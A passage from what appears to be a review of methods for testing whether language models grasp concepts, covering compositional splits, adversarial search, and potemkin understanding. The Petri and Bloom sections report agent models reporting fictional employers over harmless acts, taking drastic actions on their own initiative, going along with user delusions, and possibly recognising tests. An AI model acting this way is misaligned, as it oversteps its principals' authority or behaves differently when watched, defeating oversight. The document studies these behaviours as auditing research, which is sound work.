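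Without the shared label, the phrases helped only when they appeared in both positions. This fits the idea that the model needs evidence that different kinds of noun phrase can fill the same positions. The scores above 80% are much less interesting, because the shared label makes "painting" another preposition. The model then has direct evidence that a prepositional phrase can describe a subject, and only the words "on", "in" and "beside" are new in that position.

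In a larger experiment, Moisio and colleagues simplified the formulas and added one kind of variety at a time. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, more sentences | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| + "painting" phrases in subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| + "painting" phrases in objects | 16.8% | 8.5 |
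| + adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses ("that walked") | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| + plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

No training sentence had a prepositional phrase in its subject. The first row also rules out the amount of data as the explanation, since its training set has 60% more sentences than the original and the results are no better. Extra tenses don't add new kinds of noun phrase, and the small gain from them could be due to chance.

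The last step is harder to interpret. The invented phrases put a made-up word between two nouns ("the dog a2 a deck"), the same pattern as "the dog on a deck". Their formulas use a different label, so the model still has to infer something, but the resemblance may explain part of the jump to 92.4%.

Moisio and colleagues then created 120 versions of SCAN with different numbers of made-up verbs and structures. When a version had little variety of the relevant type, accuracy on a new item was 0% to 3%. When it had a lot, accuracy was 60% to 90%, and new structures were no harder than new verbs. Each new structure in SCAN has its own signal word, such as "opposite", so learning one may resemble learning a word more than the COGS task does.

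Adding the wrong type of variety could lower accuracy. When the training data already had 90 extra verbs, adding 90 extra verb phrases reduced accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because the dataset's fixed size left fewer examples of each pattern.

These results also cast doubt on compound divergence as a measure of difficulty. In the SCAN experiments, more variety raised both the divergence and the accuracy. The example with doctors and salesmen shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of the training stories are about lying doctors and 5% about truthful salesmen. If the tester replaces a random half of the training stories with stories about nurses, who lie as often as they tell the truth, the compound divergence rises from 0.21 to 0.26 and the atom divergence from 0 to 0.15. Yet the stories about nurses are useful evidence that honesty doesn't depend on a person's job.

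SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, has many more structural tasks. Greater variety and a simpler format raised average accuracy on it from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy on one task rose from near zero to around 80%, but on another, with relative clauses in subjects, it reached only 1.8%. A lack of type diversity is therefore the best-supported explanation for the failure on "the cake on the plate", but it doesn't account for every structural failure. Moisio and colleagues don't claim that enough variety would bring a Transformer to human level.

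### When nobody knows what the model has seen

Compositional splits depend on controlling what the model learns from. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of text, and outsiders rarely know what was in it. A tester can leave lying doctors out of the examples in a prompt, but the training data certainly included some, in novels and news reports. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this combination leakage. A pass may still be a good sign about the model's behaviour, but it is no longer evidence that the model worked out a new combination.

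One solution is to invent tasks and train small models on them from scratch. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses coloured shapes on a grid and 28 basic operations, such as moving, rotating and cropping. Combining up to five operations in sequence can produce millions of different tasks.

In one study, researchers trained four kinds of model on single operations and some pairs, then tested them on new pairs of the same operations. The best model got 81.0% of the familiar tasks right but only 0.1% of the new pairs. Models often carried out an operation they had practised instead of the one the task specified. The models did much better when only the scene changed. After training on scenes with one or two shapes, the best ones scored 90.1% on scenes with three or four.

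Low variety may be part of the reason here too. One experiment, for instance, builds its tasks from moving up, rotating and mirroring. It would be useful to know whether training on pairs from all 28 operations would help with new pairs.

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave similar puzzles to large models, with five worked examples in each prompt. Some prompts named the operations, and others used codes such as "t1". The table shows how many of 50 puzzles two of the models solved.

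| Test puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes | o3, names | o3, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination shown in the examples | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| New pair of operations | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| New sequence of three operations | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |

Both models did worse on new pairs, which Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues attribute to a fundamental gap in reasoning. But Gemini solved more of the three-step puzzles than the two-step ones when it had the names, so novelty can't be the only difficulty. When the prompt uses codes, five examples may also be too few to determine what each code means. The two models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

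Xu and colleagues use a test that needs no split. They show a model every possible case and ask it to write a program that produces the right outputs. Each input is a string of four letters, with two options for each letter, and each output is a grid of 16 cells. Each letter controls four cells. Since there are only 16 possible inputs, a program could make no errors by listing them all with their grids, as in a tiny version of Block's lookup table.

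Their measure rewards programs that treat the letters separately:

score = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40).

L is the number of letters and cells in the program's rules, plus 20 for every input it gets wrong. A program that lists all 16 inputs has 16 rules with four letters and 16 cells each, so L = 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 and it scores 0. A program that links each of the eight letter options to its four cells has L = 8 × (1 + 4) = 40 and scores 100. Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 100.

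When each letter controlled one row of the grid, in order, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 and Gemini 2.5 averaged 92.9. When the letters controlled scattered cells, their scores fell to 0.7 and 10.0, although the examples determined the rule just as fully. Shuffling which letter controlled which row alone reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 84.7 to 79.0. The models seem to have relied partly on familiar layouts.

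Four models also took an ordinary test in which they saw eight cases and predicted the output for a new one. Their accuracy was not clearly related to their program scores. On one layout, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted 86.7% of the new grids correctly but scored 1.9 for its programs. Poor programming probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model wrote correct programs every time Xu and colleagues described the rule in words.

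The program score measures whether a model can find and write down a compact description. This is a different ability from classifying new cases correctly, so the score cannot replace a compositional split. A program that lists all 16 cases follows the same sorting rule as one that treats the letters separately, and no other inputs exist on which the two could differ.

### A truthful report of a lie

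For the deception lesson, one useful combination is an honest report of someone else's lie. Suppose Steffi knows there is a philosophy talk on Friday but tells Paul there isn't one, and he believes her. Lena then tells Omar, "Steffi told Paul there was no talk. She secretly wanted him to miss it." Everything Lena says is true, and she wants Omar to know what happened, so she isn't deceiving him under the intention rule.

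The story nevertheless contains a false statement, the word "secretly" and a person who ends up mistaken. A model that uses any of the three shortcuts will therefore give the wrong answer about Lena. HateCheck's quoted hate speech exposes models that rely on shortcuts in the same way.

The question has to name the people involved. If the tester asks only whether the story is deceptive, "yes" is a reasonable answer, because Steffi did deceive Paul.

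A compositional split could include reports in the training data but save reports about actual lies for the test:

| What Steffi tells Paul | What Lena tells Omar | Part of the split | Is Lena deceiving Omar? | Answer of a model that reacts to any lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | That Steffi told the truth | training | no | no |
| The truth | That Steffi lied | training | yes | yes |
| A lie | That Steffi lied | test | no | yes |
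| A lie | That Steffi told the truth | test | yes | yes |

A model that reacts to any lie in the story fits the training data perfectly and gets half the test right, so the tester should mark the two kinds of test story together.

This split may be unfair by the 2019 standard, because the training data never include a report of a lie. The company could add honest reports of thefts, quarrels and broken promises. These wouldn't strictly rule out the shortcut, but they would give the model varied evidence that describing a misdeed is different from committing one. If the company started from a large language model, the model's earlier training data would already have included many honest reports of lies, so a pass would be weak evidence of what this lesson taught it.

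A model can get all four rows of the split right by using a narrower version of the false-statement rule, which checks only whether Lena's own words are false. To detect this rule, the tester needs one more combination, in which Lena misleads Omar about the lie without saying anything false. She might tell him, "Steffi did speak to Paul about Friday", hoping he will conclude that Paul knows about the talk.

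## Adversarial search for the edge of a concept

A fixed test gives every model the same items. In an adversarial search, a person or program chooses each new case based on one model's earlier answers, following up any sign of weakness to find something the model gets wrong. Contrast sets differ from this because the experts who write them do not consult a model.

### The five steps

Suppose the invented company's testers suspect that its model has learned the outcome rule, on which a story is deceptive if someone ends up mistaken. They might proceed like this:

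1. Propose a case. Mary tries to mislead John about her date, but he already knows about it.
2. Query the model. It answers "not deceptive".
3. Check the true label. People who haven't seen the model's answer apply the intention rule and agree that the story is deceptive, because a failed attempt counts.
4. Keep the failure.
5. Vary it. The testers write about a forged letter that the recipient recognises at once, and a false alibi that the police never believe. If the model gets these wrong too, the first failure was probably not a slip.

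Adversarial search helps most when failures are rare. If each attempt has a probability p of exposing a failure, the chance of exposing at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. If one random story in a thousand contains the kind of case the model gets wrong, a tester needs about 3,000 stories for a 95% chance of finding one. A tester whose guesses about what the model will get wrong are right one time in twenty needs 59 attempts for the same chance.

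### People against a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to write natural language inference examples that models would get wrong. Each writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence for which that answer was correct but the model gave a different one. The writer saw the model's probabilities after every attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people then checked the label of each apparent model failure, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the team trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and the writers tried to fool that one.

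In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field and the crowd chanted its name. The writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model got it wrong.

| Round | Model under attack | Model disagreed with the writer | Checkers confirmed the error | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
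| 3 | RoBERTa with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in the first round but only about half in the other two. Label checking becomes more important as models improve. If writers mislabel 5% of yes-or-no cases, bad labels cause about a third of the apparent failures for a model that errs on 10% of cases, and 84% for a model that errs on 1%.

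The dataset stayed difficult for years. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, and none exceeded 70% on the third round, not even Llama 3.1 405B. Adding training data from older datasets doesn't seem to help much. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that 600,000 extra pairs from such datasets added only 0.6 points for its system.

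Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a web platform, *Dynabench*, with four tasks. For the hate speech task, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In the later rounds, the analysts made small edits to about half of their entries to reverse the correct answer. After four rounds, the retrained model scored 94% on HateCheck, compared with just over 60% for the two BERT models in the original HateCheck study.

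Kiela and colleagues give confirmed error rates of 33% to 44% for the four tasks. The inference rate, 33.24%, can't apply to all 170,294 inference examples, because 169,265 of them came from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which had a confirmed error rate of 9.52%. The higher rate probably describes only the newest round.

### Models that do the searching

A language model can propose test cases instead of a person. In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2022, a model writes tests while a person's feedback steers it towards real bugs. According to a survey, *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), this made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs. If so, AdaTest helped far more than the templates in the CheckList study, which brought only a small gain. A successor, AdaTest++, from *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), gives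 people more help grouping failures into patterns and testing hunches about them.

Newer tools automate most of the loop. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents the results of any tools the model uses, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities. In the first study, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models served as both auditors and judges, giving 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test.

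Some findings concern the concept of wrongdoing. Anthropic placed models as agents in fictional companies, where they came across troubling documents. Some models tried to report their employer for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. The water documents said explicitly that the dumping was safe, but also mentioned keeping it "under wraps". Models reported harmless acts less often than real wrongdoing, so the difference did affect their behaviour. Anthropic suspects they were partly playing a role in a familiar kind of story.

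A rule that treats secrecy as a sign of guilt would produce the same behaviour, much like the cue-word rule for deception. But when Anthropic added remarks such as "The FDA cannot find out about this", reporting rose measurably only in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, so secrecy alone is a poor explanation for the other models' reporting.

Petri looks for unexpected behaviour, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a known behaviour occurs. In Bloom, one model studies a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and acts them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including going along with a user's delusions. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for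 each pairing of model and behaviour.

The weak point of an automated search is the label check, because a model replaces the human checkers. On 40 transcripts, scores from Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with human scores. That figure may be slightly too high, since the team had refined the instructions by studying this judge's mistakes. When Petri judges scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 seemed to judge OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. A high score is therefore a reason for a person to read the transcript, which Anthropic also recommends.

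Both tools are in use. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, now develops Petri, whose third version incorporates Bloom.

### Predicting failures from a model's internal geometry

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong before anyone writes questions about them. They use "concept" loosely, for any piece that a task combines, such as a fact or a language. Their method uses the model's internal activations, so it isn't a behavioural test, but behavioural testers can use it to choose which cases to try.

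The idea is that a model stores each piece as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If two directions are at right angles, the model can easily keep the pieces apart. If they are close, the pieces may interfere when a question needs both. Lu and colleagues measure this with

interference = max<sub>i</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> |cos(a<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)|,

where a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub> are the directions involved. For two pieces, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles and 0.5 when they point the same way.

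One task used two-step questions, such as what year the person who wrote *1984* was born. Lu and colleagues took one direction from a question about who wrote *1984* and another from a question about George Orwell's birth year. They kept only cases where the model answered both correctly. Another task asked for facts in ten languages other than English. The table compares the failure rate among all questions with a score for the method. The score is roughly the share of failures among the questions the method flags, averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs.

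| Task | Model | Failure rate | Score of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama 3.2 3B | 78.4% | 87.3% |
| Two-step questions | OLMo 7B | 78.6% | 83.6% |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5 14B | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9% | 41.9% |
| Facts in Korean | Llama 3.2 3B | 71.0% | 76.9% |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5 14B | 23.7% | 22.6% |

The method beat the failure rate in 29 of 30 combinations of model and language. The exception was Chinese on Qwen, perhaps because Qwen learned many facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to combine an English fact with a language. The gains are often modest. On two-step questions, the correlation between interference and correct answers in Llama 3.2 was −0.21, so interference accounts for only about 4% of the variation in correctness.

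Lu and colleagues ran several controls on small models that they trained on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice". Interference generally still predicted failures among commands with the same number of pieces, so command length alone didn't explain the result. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated with failure more strongly than word frequency or co-occurrence did. They also trained models on identical data with different random seeds and kept 75. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of failure predictions from worst to best. A model's own predictions ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. This difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the method detects seems to be common to all the copies.

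Activations cluster by the general type of question, and the results depend heavily on subtracting each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this subtraction, the score for Llama 3.2's two-step questions fell to 77.8%, slightly below the failure rate, and high interference was associated with correct answers. Lu and colleagues chose the Llama 3.2 clusters by eye. They used an automatic method for the other large models, and interference still predicted failures, which makes it less likely that the original choice of clusters produced the result.

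### What a search establishes

One verified failure, however many attempts it took to find, shows that a model doesn't follow the intended rule everywhere. Testers should first repeat the case to rule out a one-off error. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that scores varied most in scenarios with middling averages.

A search that finds nothing is only as informative as the searcher is capable. Suppose a tester starts with even odds between the concept and a shortcut, and the searcher would expose the shortcut with probability d and never reports a false failure. By the same Bayesian reasoning as for a single test, the probability of the concept after an unsuccessful search is

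1 / (2 − d).

With d = 0.2, this is only 0.56. With d = 0.9, it is 0.91.

Testers can estimate d by planting faults and seeing whether the searcher finds them. Gupta and colleagues gave models ten odd habits through hidden instructions, and Bloom's scores clearly separated nine of the altered models from the unaltered versions. The tenth habit was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. Bloom had a description of each habit, so the result gives little evidence about the chance of finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

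The choice of searcher can also change the result a lot. One planted habit made a model increasingly peppy. The altered model scored about six points higher than the normal one on the ten-point scale when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but the difference was one point when GPT-5 ran the same scenarios.

A model may look better because the search got worse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made the scenarios more realistic, partly so that models would be less likely to recognise a test. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunities to act, which now came later and among mundane material.

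### Failures chosen to defeat one model

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to using the failures found by attacking a model as a benchmark. Such a benchmark leaves out skills the task requires if the attacked model already has them. Another model can score higher just by making different mistakes, because the test has no items that would reveal them. Bowman and Dahl also note that any imperfect model would fail a test made entirely of its own errors.

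Scores on Adversarial NLI depend partly on which model the writers attacked. BERT scores 0% on the first round's test set because the set contains only items it got wrong. RoBERTa scored 47.6% after the same training, although it was only four points ahead of BERT on MNLI. On the second round, where writers attacked RoBERTa, the original BERT scored 28.9%, higher than the 19.3% scored by a RoBERTa model with the same training as the ones under attack. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so many of the failures carried over from one model to the other.

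Kiela and colleagues recommend attacking several different models at once, keeping the items from earlier rounds, and testing on ordinary examples too. They concede that nobody can include models that don't exist yet. Bowman and Dahl think adversarial competitions can be useful for comparing how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. This is a better use of the method, as long as the searchers are equally skilled and put in equal effort.

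The objection is convincing when someone uses the failures to rank models or estimate how often they err. But if a model calls Mary's failed attempt honest, its rule isn't the intention rule, however unusual the story is.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A searcher can often change an image classifier's answer by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many such changes exploit "non-robust features", patterns that predict the right answer well in ordinary pictures but are fragile and mean nothing to people.

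In outline, their experiment involved altering a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a classifier called it a cat, then labelling it "cat". To a person, the label is plainly wrong. Yet classifiers trained on a dataset of such pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so the alterations must have contained real information that helps classifiers recognise cats.

Later work disputes how general this is. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these patterns are tied to details people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary ones, because if they were, they should also be a good basis for learning about images in general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some failures don't involve such patterns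 and are blind spots of one trained network.

A predictive pattern that people can't see is still a shortcut, because the model is meant to learn the rule people use. Testers can distinguish reliance on such a pattern from a flaw in one network by running each failed input on several retrained copies, which are less likely to share the flaw.

Text also has faint patterns, such as the weaker word cues in SNLI. A search could exploit these patterns and produce failures that seem inexplicable to a reader.

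### Where people disagree

The closer a search gets to the edge of a concept, the more likely it is to reach cases where people disagree. For example, Bowman and Dahl ask whether someone who ate a burrito has eaten a sandwich. Most Americans would say no, but some pedants and officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. For SNLI and MNLI, they chose items on which only three of the original five labellers had agreed. The most common answer changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. One premise describes a woman wearing headphones. The original majority thought it implied that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labellers said it left this open. The new labellers split 50 to 50 on another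 item, about whether someone with a parachute was falling to safety.

Models of the time were almost perfect on the items where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they disagreed. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict the majority when opinion is evenly divided. Madaan and colleagues later read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's apparent errors on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in all of them.

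Three checkers can't screen out cases on which people are evenly split. A majority of the three will support the writer's label half the time, and the search will then record a failure whenever the model gives the other answer.

A poker bluff is a case of this kind for deception. A player with a weak hand bets heavily so that her opponent will think it is strong, and he folds. She intended him to believe something false, but whether he consented is debatable. He never agreed to be wrong about this hand, although he sat down to a game in which everyone expects bluffs. The company's rule doesn't settle the question, but changing the story can. He clearly hasn't consented if she has marked the cards, and he clearly has if he asked her to bluff so that he could practise spotting it.

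One way to mark a disputed case is to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. Nie, Zhou and Bansal use the Jensen–Shannon distance,

distance = √(½ Σ p log<sub>2</sub>(p/m) + ½ Σ q log<sub>2</sub>(q/m)), with m = (p + q)/2,

where p is the share of people who choose an answer, q is the probability the model gives it, and each sum runs over the possible answers. With this logarithm, the distance is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 45 of 100 people call the bluff deceptive:

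| Model | Probability of "deceptive" | Marked against the majority | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | wrong | 0.09 |
| B | 1% | right | 0.49 |
| C | 50% on every story | undecided | 0.04 |

Marking against the majority answer rewards B for being almost certain about a question that divides people. The distance favours A over B, but it favours C most, even though C has not learned the concept of deception. Clear cases reveal this failure. For example, if 99% of people call Mary's misleading true statement deceptive, C's distance on that story is 0.53.

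Madaan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to the human spread, but even the best differed from it much more than two groups of people differed from each other. Small samples limit the precision of this comparison. With 100 people per group and opinion split nearly evenly, two groups will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance.

A model can also match public opinion closely without having learned the company's rule. If the company decides that joining a poker game counts as consent, "not deceptive" is the right answer for the bluff, and a model that has learned the rule should give that answer confidently, even if 45% of people would disagree.

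## Comparing what a model says about a concept with how it uses it

Most of the tests so far ask a model for verdicts on cases. Someone who has the concept of deception can usually also define it, make up an example, repair a story that just misses being one, and notice when her own example fails. A tester can ask one model to do all of these and check whether its answers are consistent. For example, a model applies a different rule from the one it states if it defines deception by what the speaker intends but then calls Mary's misleading reply honest because every word of it is true.

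Such a comparison can expose a fault even without an answer key. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates it plausible for a person to breathe but implausible for a dentist to breathe.

### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by explaining why short exams work for people. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. If people have only a few such misunderstandings of a concept, a handful of questions can rule them all out.

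To make this precise, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f marks each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

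S is what machine teaching calls a teaching set for f\* among the human interpretations. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. Each x where they differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate fronts with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are valid tests for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations of a concept. That condition is stronger than necessary. Models can misunderstand a concept in entirely different ways from people, and the test will still work if its questions happen to expose those misunderstandings too.

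The definition of a potemkin is also very strict. A model that passes the keystone and then misjudges one case in a thousand counts as having potemkin understanding, so it is no surprise that potemkins exist. The important questions are how common they are and what causes them.

### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models also had to classify examples, generate an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

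In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

For models that had defined a concept correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the classification error rate so that guessing, which gets half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The models therefore got 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The generation and editing rates were not doubled.

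This table undoes the doubling. The figures for each subject are averages over the seven models.

| Subject | Classification errors | Generation failures | Editing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Generation was hardest in game theory, and the extra conditions are a likely reason. A model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still miscount. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all of these tasks. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing figure mostly reflects edits to payoff tables.

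The biases have a different problem, which is that some of the labels are debatable. For the classification task, Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the label. In one post, a man worries about why his girlfriend is so private and guards her phone. It is debatable whether this shows "naive cynicism", the habit of assuming that other people have selfish motives. The models did worst at classifying the biases but best at generating and editing examples of them, which suggests that disputed labels caused some of the errors.

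No people took these tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they picked those examples for that purpose. Some students memorise definitions they can't apply. If this is common, F<sub>h</sub> contains interpretations that get the definition right and the cases wrong, so a definition is not a keystone even for people.

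Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. In a simulation, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed this longer keystone did only modestly better on ten further questions, so a few more correct answers didn't reliably identify models that would keep getting the concept right. The simulation can't show how people would have done.

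### Models that reject their own examples

A model with a consistent but wrong idea of a haiku should still recognise the haikus it writes. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model whether each text was an example. They report an average "incoherence" score of 0.22. The score is again doubled, so the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time.

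A second procedure needs no human labels. A model answers a question from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If the answer is correct, the model writes five related questions and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, then marks both versions. The score of 0.62 is twice the share of marks that differed from the expected ones, which was 31%.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong, but the procedure misses cases where a model accepts its own mistake. In their example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then disagreed with its own answer.

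But someone can know what a cousin is and still miscount the generations. A model may also fail to plant a real error, or write a question with no clear answer. These failures don't all show that the model misunderstood the concept, so 31% isn't a lower bound on misunderstanding.

The two procedures also disagree about which models are worst. All the figures below have the doubling undone.

| Model | Classification errors | Contradicted its own example | Wrong marks in the automated test |
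|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 9.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini | not tested | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

Five of the seven models given all three tests contradicted themselves far less often than they contradicted the human labels. Their own examples were probably easier to judge, but an incoherent grasp of the concepts is still a poor explanation for most of their classification errors. It is a much better explanation for the errors of the other two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

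For these models, a correct definition was weak evidence of correct use. The gap between defining and using a concept remains even if some generation failures and disputed labels are discounted. The stronger claim, that models misunderstand concepts in ways no person would, remains untested. All nine models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave newer models similar tasks but replaced named concepts with rules from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

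For each of 400 puzzles, the models also had to do five other things:

- write a program that carries out the rule,
- say which of five new pairs of grids follow it,
- invent a pair that follows it,
- repair a pair that breaks it,
- work back from a final grid to a possible starting grid.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five extra tests on only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4% of the ordinary puzzles and passed all five tests on 38.6%. MiniMax M2.5 solved 72.9% but passed all five on only 20.6%.

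Much of the drop comes from the scoring, as with contrast consistency, because one failure fails the whole set. Still, every model passed all five more often than it would have if the results were independent, because puzzles that were easy in one form tended to be easy in the others.

Repeating a single test gives a baseline for running several different ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. They found a failure in 25.5% of trials when they ran each test one more time, and in 20.2% when they ran one test five times. They conclude that varying the test finds more failures than repeating it. However, the advantage nearly disappears without the test in which the model invents a pair (15.0% against 14.4%). Many of the failures therefore seem to be ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another,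 but on only 146 in both.

They also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time, which they present as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a program that is right about every grid has to disagree with every wrong answer, so a low figure was almost guaranteed. The share of correct programs that are followed by wrong answers would be more informative. Each test also began in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and may have inferred a different rule from the same grids, as these puzzles often allow.

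On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. Team members had checked that people could solve these puzzles in their ordinary form, but nobody measured how people do on the five tests. Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) organises puzzles of this kind around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with many different puzzles for each. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models for the final grid and the rule in words. They then judged whether each rule used the intended concept, fit the example grids in an unintended way, or was wrong.

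In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 was given the colours as numbers, and it proposed finding the numbers that occur least often and returning the second smallest of them. This rule fit the examples and produced the right answer, so a tester who checked only the answer would have recorded a false pass.

OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, and people got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

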